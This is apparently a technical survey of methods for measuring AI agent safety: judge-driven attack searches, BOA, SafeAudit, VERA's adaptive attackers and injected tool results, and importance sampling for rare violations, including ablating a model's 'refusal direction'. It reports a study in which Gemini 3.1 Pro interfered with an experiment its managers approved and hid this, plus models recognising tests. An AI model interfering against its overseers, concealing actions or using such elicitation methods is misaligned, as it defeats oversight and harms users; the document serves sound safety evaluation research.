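When a judge wrongly flags an answer as harmful, an adversarial search counts the answer as a success and keeps it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this effect on four open models and several known attacks. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them, about 22%, to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. These four judges may do better on ordinary answers, since the sample contained only answers that a judge had already flagged, but those are the answers a search produces.

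One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 answers per request, with small random changes to the wording, and selects the answer that a judge rates as most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. Another attack uses the judge's score directly to improve its prompts. The evidence that this attack exploits the judge is weaker, because neither human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently as the attacks progressed.

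Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer. Collecting several flagged answers per request and having people read them both help. For agents, a program can often check the result instead. In VERA, when the language model conducting the attack reports success, the run counts as a violation only if a program confirms it, preferably from the state of the environment. VERA does not run this check when the attacking model reports failure, so it can miss violations that the model did not detect.

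### BOA: searching the model's random choices

The searches above vary what the agent reads. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) introduces BOA, which keeps the task fixed and searches the runs the model could produce from it.

The probability of a run $r$, written $\Pr(r)$, is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens that the model generates in it, under the sampling settings used in deployment. Any long text has a tiny probability, so a fixed cutoff would exclude every long run. BOA instead uses a cutoff that depends on the number of tokens $n$:

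$$\tau(n)=\epsilon\,L_n, \qquad L_n=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(r_{1:n}) \,\big|\, |r|\ge n\big].$$

Here $r_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ tokens of a run, and $L_n$ is the average probability of those tokens over runs that are at least that long. The evaluator chooses the likelihood budget $\epsilon$, a number between 0 and 1. A run is within the budget if its probability is at least $\tau(n)$ for its own length. If $T$ is the set of all such runs, the safety score is

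$$S=\frac{\sum_{r\in T,\; r \text{ safe}}\Pr(r)}{\sum_{r\in T}\Pr(r)}.$$

BOA can't list every run in $T$, so it builds a tree. Each branch adds four tokens, and each point in the tree has at most ten branches. Near the start of a reply, BOA explores many different openings. Further in, it prioritizes branches that the judge rates as more dangerous. When a reply ends in a valid tool call, the sandbox executes the call, and the result starts a new tree for the next turn. A malformed call counts as safe because it has no effect.

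The judge scores each finished run. When BOA has to leave a branch unfinished, it samples five 100-token continuations from the model and averages their scores. Each earlier point in the tree is scored as the average of its branches' scores, weighted by their probabilities, and the score at the root is the result for that task.

Lin, Suri and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench, with ten minutes per prompt. They compared BOA with a single greedy run, in which the model always chooses its most probable token. The set mixed prompts on which all four greedy runs were safe, prompts on which all four were unsafe, and prompts on which they differed. (The sampling recipe in the paper gives 48 prompts, not 72, so the exact mix is unclear.)

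Qwen2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 70B had the highest mean scores, 0.53 and 0.52. Llama-3.1 70B scored 0.88 on the prompts where every greedy run was safe, so BOA found unsafe behaviour that the greedy runs missed. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.18 on the prompts where the greedy runs differed.

The researchers also used BOA to compare defences on seven cases in which a tool result contained an attacker's instructions:

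| Model | No defence | Specific warning about such instructions | General safety instructions | No defence, less conspicuous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 | 0.679 |

Seven greedy runs per model could hardly have shown such differences. But the scores of 1.000 mean only that BOA found no unsafe run within its budget on seven cases.

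### Whether search should replace sampling

Lin, Suri and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure agent safety by search rather than sampling. Their experiment does not test this, because it compares search with a greedy run, which is not a random sample of the deployed agent's behavior. The natural test would compare search with repeated ordinary runs that generate the same number of tokens. For most of the models, BOA generated about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. If an agent has a 12% chance of a violation on some prompt, 15 ordinary runs have an 85% chance of including at least one. The share of unsafe runs also estimates the violation probability directly, and evaluators don't have to choose a budget to calculate it.

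Search can help more when violations are rare. If 1 in 10,000 runs violates the invariant, 15 ordinary runs have only about a 0.15% chance of including a violation. A search that follows dangerous branches might do far better, but an experiment could show this only if violations were this rare and both methods had equal budgets.

BOA's score is not a violation probability either. Let $m$ be the total probability of all runs within the budget, and $u$ the total probability of the unsafe ones among them. Even after a complete search, the evaluator knows only that the violation probability $p$ satisfies

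$$u \;\le\; p \;\le\; u + (1-m).$$

If $m$ is 0.30 and $u$ is 0.003, the safety score is 0.99, but the violation probability could be anything from 0.3% to 70.3%.

The runs outside the budget can easily be the majority. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the model chooses between a token with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. A typical run contains about ten of the less likely tokens. But a few very predictable runs dominate the average $L_n$, which is $0.82^{100}$, or about $2.4\times10^{-9}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a run is within the budget only if it contains at most seven of the less likely tokens, which excludes about 79% of runs. An agent that can word a leak in a million ways may therefore leak regularly even though every leaking run is outside the budget.

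The paper also defines the score inconsistently. The formula weights runs by probability, but in the description of the experiments, the score is the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. Because BOA searches for dangerous branches, an unweighted fraction would make the agent look less safe than it is.

BOA needs the probability of every token, which companies often don't provide for their closed models. It also assumes the environment always responds the same way to a given tool call. A customer might answer the same question differently on another day, and the score doesn't account for that variation.

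### Cases that existing benchmarks miss

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) searches for situations in which an agent harms an honest user by mistake. Its system, SafeAudit, first asks a language model to list sequences of tool calls and how each could go wrong. For example, the agent might choose between two search results without saying so, act on outdated information, or fail to check that an action worked. The model then turns each pattern into requests from different kinds of users. In the shop, a customer might ask for a refund on "my last order" after placing two orders on the same day.

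To find out whether an existing benchmark already covers these cases, the researchers convert the benchmark's failures into written rules. They reduce the rules to a small set that prevents all of the failures and add them to the agent's instructions one at a time. After adding each rule, they rerun the generated cases and remove any that the judge now considers safe. The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases that remain at the end.

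Chen and colleagues report that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviour. They generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments, four from each of three benchmarks, and the uncovered rates varied widely:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.8% to 69.6% | 52.2% to 63.2% | 11.0% to 27.8% |
| AgentHarm | 12.8% to 18.6% | 6.4% to 10.4% | 12.2% to 19.6% |
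| ToolSafety | 41.6% to 78.0% | 5.6% to 30.2% | 10.2% to 34.6% |

All rates for AgentHarm were below 20%. Rates for the stronger GPT-5 were also all below 20%, and ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% in five Agent-SafetyBench environments. The benchmark's test cases don't change with the model, so part of the variation must come from the agents. If an agent has the right rule and ignores it, SafeAudit still counts the failure as a gap in the benchmark. The percentages also describe cases written to cause trouble, not typical customer requests.

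The procedure works poorly for rare violations. A case remains only if the judge finds it unsafe after every added rule, so a case that fails half the time will probably drop out by chance. SafeAudit therefore finds persistent failures, like those of agent B in the opening example, but would miss those of an agent like A, which fails on 1% of its runs.

### Automated attackers and Bayesian search

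VERA (Feng et al., July 2026) covers far more kinds of harm. The researchers used a language model to extract 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments from about 800 papers. They combined these into 39,078 candidate goals and turned 1,600 of them into complete test cases, each with a starting state and a program that detects the violation. A control agent then attacks the target over at most ten turns. After each turn, it uses the target's reply, the recorded tool calls and any changes in the environment to choose its next message.

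| Agent | Violations: attacker writes the user's messages | Violations: attacker also alters tool results | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.2% | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Codex | 91.1% | 95.8% | 69.1% |
| OpenClaw | 82.8% | 89.1% | 58.0% |
| Hermes | 93.4% | 97.8% | 74.8% |
| Average | 90.6% | 93.9% | 70.5% |

Feng and colleagues attribute the 20.1-point difference between 70.5% and 90.6% to the control agent's ability to adapt. But 70.5% is a rate of completed tasks and 90.6% is a rate of violations, so the difference has no clear meaning. A comparison with fixed attack messages on the same cases would show how much adapting helps. Still, the high violation rates show that these agents can break many different rules when an attacker has ten turns to persuade them.

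A Gaussian process needs a distance between inputs, so researchers applying Bayesian optimisation to text use embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combined a Gaussian process with a language model to test image recognition systems. It worked best when failures followed a pattern, such as a colour missing from the training data, and less well when they were scattered at random. *ProEval* (2026) uses Gaussian processes to map the whole region of inputs where a generative model fails, which suits an evaluator who wants to know every way to break a rule.

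In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents much like the shop's. Their method extracts policy conditions from the agent's replies, such as that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class, and combines each condition with one of 91 instructions for varying a test, such as leaving out a required detail. In the retail domain, 126 conditions gave 11,466 combinations, and the search could try only 400. A Bayesian bandit algorithm chose the instruction for each attempt, balancing new options against those that had worked before.

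A human expert confirmed 12 violations in 1,176 tests across four domains; nine were in retail. In the airline domain, the search needed 52 attempts to write 50 tests when it chose combinations adaptively and about 75 when it chose them at random. But both versions found the same number of valid tests that the agent failed, an average of 0.3 per run. One likely reason is that the algorithm gets its full reward when the agent passes a test, because a failure might only mean that the test was faulty. It therefore learns to write valid tests but gets no extra reward for finding violations. Replacing the bandit with a Gaussian process barely changed the number of attempts or the share of valid tests.

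### Testing the search itself

A search can fail because the attacker is weak or unwilling. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that a model can accurately explain why an attack on it failed and still be reluctant to write a stronger one. If the same model is both attacker and target, some of its apparent robustness may come from this reluctance. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GPT-5.6 served as an auditor, a model that tries to draw out bad behaviour from another model. In the tests of harmful requests, it produced results only in the condition that gave it a real codebase, because its refusals invalidated the other two conditions.

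Evaluators can measure how good a search is by planting violations for it to find. Lin, Yu and colleagues created eight faulty agents in each of two domains by rewriting one passage of the policy. Their tests detected all eight faults in the airline domain but only four in retail. An earlier method, AgentEval, found five in airline and two in retail with fewer than a third as many tests. *AuditBench* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and are trained not to admit it. Investigator agents sometimes failed even when their tools could uncover relevant evidence, because they used the tools too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not draw the right conclusion from it.

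The shop could plant a fault by removing the sentence about approvals from its agent's instructions. If a search can't find the resulting wrongful deletions, then finding none in the real agent is weak evidence that there are none. A search that finds planted faults may still miss subtler ones.

### The dispute over realism

A single violation under contrived inputs proves that a violation is possible, but people disagree about how much that matters. It depends partly on who could supply the inputs. Any customer can send the shop's agent a bizarre message, and anyone can e-mail it a document, but only the shop can change its instructions or its database. A violation still matters if an attacker could supply the input that causes it, even if no ordinary customer would.

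In both of VERA's attack settings, the attacker writes the user's messages. This fits the shop, where the user is a dishonest customer, but it fits a personal coding assistant less well, because the main worry there is often that an honest user's agent will read a hostile web page. VERA has no setting in which only the tool results are hostile, so its figures do not measure how often an outsider could take over an honest user's agent.

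Realism matters more when nobody is attacking the agent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the other roles. In one scenario, managers overrule an AI research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did so in 200 runs.

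Lynch and colleagues warn that these numbers are not a fair ranking of the models. They developed the scenario by trying it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might fail in a version tuned to them. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion changed its behaviour.

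Some critics regard such findings as anecdotes without proper controls. *Propensity Inference* (2026) addresses this criticism by varying 12 features of the environment independently and fitting a statistical model to more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts between goals. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) also separated the conditions and found that an opportunity to break a rule and a ready justification for doing so had more consistent effects than pressure. Such experiments show which conditions cause violations but not how often those conditions arise in deployment, which an operator might learn from its own logs.

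Other researchers try to make the tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures for this, along with 70 new scenarios. Researchers often measure progress by the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge mistakes a test transcript for the real one beside it. In tests of whether models cheat on their tasks, researchers from Anthropic's fellows programme raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, perhaps because the less realistic tests were already accurate or because the models still recognised the more realistic ones.

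*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had the auditor revise its work and placed the target in real agent software. According to the accompanying post, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, the two methods together tripled the win rate and made models mention being in a test much less often. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more natural wording alone did not help, and attributes this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural flow of the conversations. Harmful scenarios are hard to avoid, because a search for rare, dangerous violations has to create situations that seldom occur in ordinary use.

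*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore starts each test from a real session and lets the auditor continue it. The researchers check whether the continuation looks less real than the session it came from. A third of their real comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not identify a session as a test.

The win rate is also unreliable. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness*, found that judges rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in the pair. Win rates also implied more realism than the same judges' scores for single transcripts, by 4 to 7 percentage points when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge and by 28 to 45 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, an evaluator could mistake a poor imitation of deployment for a good one.

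## Estimating rare violations by importance sampling

A search can show that the shop's agent is able to delete a record without approval, but the shop also needs to know whether this happens once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. The simplest way to find out is to run the agent many times under ordinary conditions and calculate the share of independent runs in which the violation occurs, called the Monte Carlo estimate. When violations are rare, this takes too many runs to be practical. Importance sampling tries to reduce the number of runs needed by running a modified agent that fails more often, then correcting the estimate for the modification.

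### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

Suppose each run has violation probability $p$, and $k$ of $n$ independent runs contain a violation. The estimate is $\hat p = k/n$, and its variance is $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing its standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of violations, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations. If $p$ is 1 in a million, the evaluator needs about 100 million runs. At one minute per run, that would take a single copy of the agent about 190 years. With a more realistic 10,000 runs, the evaluator has a 99% chance of seeing no violations and estimating $p$ as zero.

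### Reweighting runs from a modified agent

Let $P(r)$ be the probability that the deployed agent, called the target, produces run $r$. Let $h(r)$ be 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 if it does not. The violation probability is the sum of $P(r)h(r)$ over all runs. Now choose a second distribution $Q$, called the proposal, and multiply and divide each term by $Q(r)$:

$$p=\sum_r P(r)\,h(r)=\sum_r Q(r)\,\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}\,h(r).$$

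The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from $Q$. The evaluator can therefore draw $r_1,\dots,r_n$ from the proposal and compute

$$\hat p_Q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(r_i)\,h(r_i),\qquad w(r)=\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}.$$

The ratio $w(r)$ is the importance weight. If the proposal makes a violating run 1,000 times more likely, that run counts as a thousandth of a violation. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals $p$, as long as the proposal can produce every violating run that the target can.

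For an agent, $P(r)$ also includes the probabilities of customers' replies and tool results, which nobody knows. These cancel if the target and the proposal work in the same environment, so the weight depends only on the tokens $y_t$ that the model wrote:

$$w(r)=\prod_{t}\frac{P(y_t\mid \text{everything before})}{Q(y_t\mid \text{everything before})}.$$

The best proposal is $Q^*(r)=P(r)h(r)/p$. It produces only violating runs, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single run gives the exact answer. We can't use this proposal directly because its formula contains the unknown $p$, but it shows that a good proposal should make violations common without changing their relative probabilities.

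For example, let $p$ be 0.0001, and suppose a proposal raises it to 0.1 by making every violating run 1,000 times more likely, so that each violating run has weight 0.001. One sample contributes 0.001 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.0001 and its variance is $0.001^2\times0.1\times0.9=9\times10^{-8}$. Dividing by the squared mean gives a relative variance of 9. With $n$ samples the relative error is $\sqrt{9/n}$, so reaching 10% takes 900 samples, compared with about a million for plain Monte Carlo.

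### A proposal that misses half of the failures

Real proposals raise the probability of some violating runs more than others. Suppose the agent can break the record rule by sending a record to the wrong address or by quoting another customer's details in a reply, each with probability 0.00005. The proposal raises the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged.

In 900 samples, the wrong-address violation occurs about 90 times with weight 0.0005, which gives an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true value. The other violation has a 4.4% chance of occurring in those samples. If it occurs once, its weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 0.00116, nearly 12 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates over many repetitions, but an evaluator who uses it once will probably get an estimate of about half the true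 value.

Evaluators usually check the weights by computing the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the 90 violating runs, which all have the same weight, this gives 90, the highest possible value. The relative error appears to be about 10% but is actually about 236%, and reducing it to 10% would take roughly 500,000 samples. Checking the estimate against ordinary runs would also take many samples. The evaluator would need about 200,000 runs to tell the two values apart, with 10 violations expected at the lower value and 20 at the higher.

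The best-known rule for choosing the number of samples can fail here too. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that in fairly general settings the necessary number is about $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ideal proposal from the actual one, the average of $\log(Q^*(r)/Q(r))$ over violating runs. For the proposal that misses half of the failures, $e^{D}$ is only about 220, yet 900 samples usually give the wrong answer. This is because the error bound in the full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, is small only if these logarithms are mostly close to their average. In this example, half are far below the average and half are far above it.

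Physical systems can also fail in several ways. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests its method on a balancing pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. The proposal depends on the pendulum's current state and learns to push it further in the direction it already leans, so it finds both kinds of fall. A proposal that always pushed left would miss the falls to the right. Covering every kind of failure is harder for an AI agent, because nobody can list all the ways it might leak a record.

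Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, produced such an error with a small story-writing model. Their proposal for highly toxic stories gave an estimate of $4.5\times10^{-5}$, close to the reference value of $4.4\times10^{-5}$. When they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate was $1.2\times10^{-4}$, less than half the reference value of $2.9\times10^{-4}$, presumably because the proposal seldom generated the milder stories that now counted. An evaluator whose examples of harm are too narrow could make the same mistake without noticing.

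Very uneven weights can also make estimates erratic. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but "can also give infinite variance". One precaution is to draw a tenth of the complete runs from the target distribution and use the combined distribution as $Q$, so that no weight can exceed 10. This limits the overestimates, but it doesn't make the missed failures appear more often.

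Large overestimates are always uncommon. The estimate is never negative and its average is $p$, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\hat p_Q\ge k\,p)\le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The estimate therefore has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true value $p$, however poor the proposal. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower limit for $p$ with 95% confidence. No similar upper limit exists, because a proposal can miss almost all the failures. Importance sampling can give firm evidence that an agent is dangerous, but the strength of any evidence that it is safe depends on how well the proposal covers the failures.

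### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Researchers can apply importance sampling to a language model by treating either the input or the answer as random. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix the query and estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

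They first measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A language model judge decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
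| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it gave harmful answers to more.

Some of these harmful answers may be judging errors, since even a very low false alarm rate can produce some false alarms over 10,000 answers. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that errors don't explain all of them. Even if all of its flagged answers were false alarms spread evenly over the requests, the error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000, far too low to produce 74.0%. But a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, so people would need to read a sample of the flagged answers from each model.

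To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues modify the target model while it runs. They compute its average hidden state on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a "refusal direction" $v$. They then remove part of that direction from every hidden state $s$:

$$\tilde s = s-\lambda\, v v^\top s,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the weights less even. Two other settings keep the proposal closer to the target. The proposal can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the target's at each step. It can also switch to the unmodified target after a chosen number of tokens, and each token's ratio is 1 from then on.

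The researchers choose these settings by the cross-entropy method, looking for the proposal $Q_\phi$ with the smallest divergence from the ideal one. They sample answers $x_i$ using randomly chosen settings, weight them by $w(x_i)$, and choose the settings $\phi$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\,\log Q_\phi(x_i).$$

This favours proposals that give high probability to the harmful answers the target is most likely to write. A tenth of the requests is enough to choose the settings, which are then used for every request.

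With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is less convincing for the rarest answers. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference value has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference value was zero. Some of their estimates are as low as $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too low to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples.

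Liu and colleagues had less success with the method on Llama-3.1-8B. For disinformation, 2.34% of the proposal's answers were harmful, compared with 2.59% of ordinary answers, so the steering hadn't made harm more common. The method estimated the ordinary rate at 1.79%. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and this is a poor test of rare-event estimation because the same number of ordinary samples would have had a relative error of only about 19%. Still, the result shows that an evaluator should check whether a proposal raises the violation rate before relying on it.

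An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of the query. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million for the original and 19% for the worst rewrite. The team also uses its estimates to forecast the risk from untested queries.

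### Training a proposal by Iterative Unalignment

Steering requires examples of the bad behaviour, which are hard to get if it occurs once in a billion runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by training a copy of the target to fail. They change its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. (Engineers also call these weights, but they have nothing to do with importance weights.)

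The method aims to reduce both parts of the relative variance of a single sample:

$$\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}.$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's runs that contain a violation, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of violating runs. With equal weights $\chi^2$ is zero, so $r=0.1$ gives the relative variance of 9 calculated earlier. For the proposal that missed half of the failures, $\chi^2$ is about 500 and the relative variance is about 5,000.

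To increase $r$, the method needs a surrogate, which is Yang and colleagues' term for a training signal that is informative even when no run contains a violation. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate can be the log probability of that word, averaged over all positions in the text. For the shop's deletion rule, it might be the log probability of calling the deletion tool. This surrogate would also encourage approved deletions, which waste samples but don't distort the estimate, because a separate exact check decides what counts as a violation. A surrogate that doesn't cover some kinds of violation is more dangerous, because the proposal may miss them.

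To keep $\chi^2$ small, the method adds a penalty for every step at which the proposal's token probabilities differ from the target's. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal concentrates on a few violating runs and the estimates become far too low. If it is too strong, violations stay rare. The program therefore adjusts the penalty after each batch of runs, strengthening it when the effective sample size is below a chosen share of the batch and weakening it when it is above. Once a tenth of the runs contain violations, it uses only the weights of those runs. As in the earlier example, the weights cannot show whether the proposal has missed other ways a violation can occur. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

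To test such low estimates, the researchers needed events whose true probabilities they could calculate. They mostly asked whether a particular token $v$ would appear in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a continuation. For each ordinary run, they added up the model's probability of writing $v$ at every position before its first appearance:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}P(v\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\;\mathbf{1}\{v\text{ has not yet appeared}\}.$$

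The average of this sum equals the event's probability, and every run contributes to it even if the token never appears. About a million runs gave a relative error of 1.3% for an event with probability 1 in a billion. Counting how often the token appears would take about 100 billion runs to reach a relative error of 10%.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the usual measure of accuracy. The squared relative error is 1 for an estimate of zero but 81 for an estimate ten times too high, so a useless method that always returns zero can look good. Their quantile log error is the 95th percentile of

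$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat p_Q}{p}\right|$$

over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero has infinite error. This suits very small probabilities, but it is lenient about missed failures. Missing half of the violations gives an error of only about 0.3.

The table shows how many runs each method needed to reach a quantile log error of 1 on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. The last column compares total computing time, including the time to train the proposal. Each single-token row is an average over ten events.

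| Event | Probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 10 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One token within 50 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in order within 10 | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order within 10 | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
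| Three tokens in order within 10 | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 29,000 | 256 | None (2.4 times slower) |

The paper's headline saving of more than 800-fold applies to single-token events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ on GPT-2 Small. It holds at all three lengths and at every accuracy level the researchers plotted. Savings were smaller for three tokens partly because those events were less rare, but the any-order events were also harder because the proposal had to cover every possible order. For events as common as 1 in 10,000, training can use more compute than it saves.

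On Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, Iterative Unalignment needed 1,445 runs where plain Monte Carlo needed 135 million, again for single tokens within 10. The researchers also tested the search from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) on five single-token events. This search repeatedly cuts a text at a random point and rewrites the rest. Given somewhat more computing time than Iterative Unalignment, it never produced the three events rarer than 1 in 100,000, while Iterative Unalignment estimated all three to within a factor of 1.4.

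These results show that sampling from a trained proposal distribution can estimate probabilities as low as about 1 in a billion in short texts, when the event can be checked exactly and has an obvious surrogate. A harmful tool call may meet both conditions, but a leak that the agent can paraphrase meets neither.

### Why long agent runs are harder

An agent may write 10,000 tokens in one run, and each token the modified model writes multiplies the importance weight by another ratio. Text the agent only reads, such as a long document, adds no ratios of its own.

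Only violating runs contribute to the estimate, so what matters is how much the weights vary among them. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.05$, which means that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 5%. If these logarithms are independent and roughly normal, the logarithm of the weight after $n$ tokens is normal with variance $n\sigma^2$. For such weights, the effective sample size as a share of the violating runs is

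$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=e^{-n\sigma^2}.$$

| Tokens written by the proposal | Standard deviation of the log weight | Effective share of the violating runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 1 in 70 billion |

At 10,000 tokens, two runs whose log weights are one standard deviation apart differ in weight by a factor of about 150. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few runs with enormous weights, and most tests will include none of them. The measured effective sample size doesn't show how bad this is, because it can't be less than 1. In a test with 1,000 violating runs, it is always at least 1/1,000 of the number of those runs.

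Measures based on squared weights overstate the typical error because a few extreme weights dominate them. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the mean squared error is infinite but the sample-size threshold of Chatterjee and Diaconis is finite. In the 10,000-token example, that threshold is about 270,000 violating runs. Because the log weights vary so much, a reliable estimate would take many more, each a complete agent run.

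The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. Many tokens in an agent's output, such as those in a copied address, are almost certain under both models, so their ratios will be close to 1. Ratios at neighbouring tokens may also be correlated, which can make the weights vary more or less than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues found no steady loss of accuracy between 10 and 50 tokens, but 50 tokens is a small fraction of an agent run.

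Modifying the model for only part of the run can limit the problem. If the proposal generates 100 tokens and the unmodified target generates the other 9,900, the effective share returns to 78%. The shop could steer its agent only while the agent decides whether to call the deletion tool. This works if the violation depends on those tokens. If the agent misread a customer's message 5,000 tokens earlier, steering the final decision may not make that kind of failure more common.

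Angell and colleagues write out the estimator for conversations with several turns and for models that reason before answering, but they haven't tested either. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before its answer, and each one adds a factor to the product of likelihood ratios. Splitting methods avoid this product by drawing every token from the unmodified model.

### What access the evaluator needs

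Plain Monte Carlo requires only the ability to run the agent and check the result. Importance sampling also requires the target's probability for each token sampled from the proposal, computed under the deployed sampling settings. If the deployed agent uses top-$p$ sampling, many of the proposal's runs may contain a token that the target could never choose, and those runs get zero weight. Even small errors in the probabilities can also distort the weights. If the calculated log ratio is off by 0.001 at every token in the same direction, the weight after 10,000 tokens is wrong by a factor of about 22,000.

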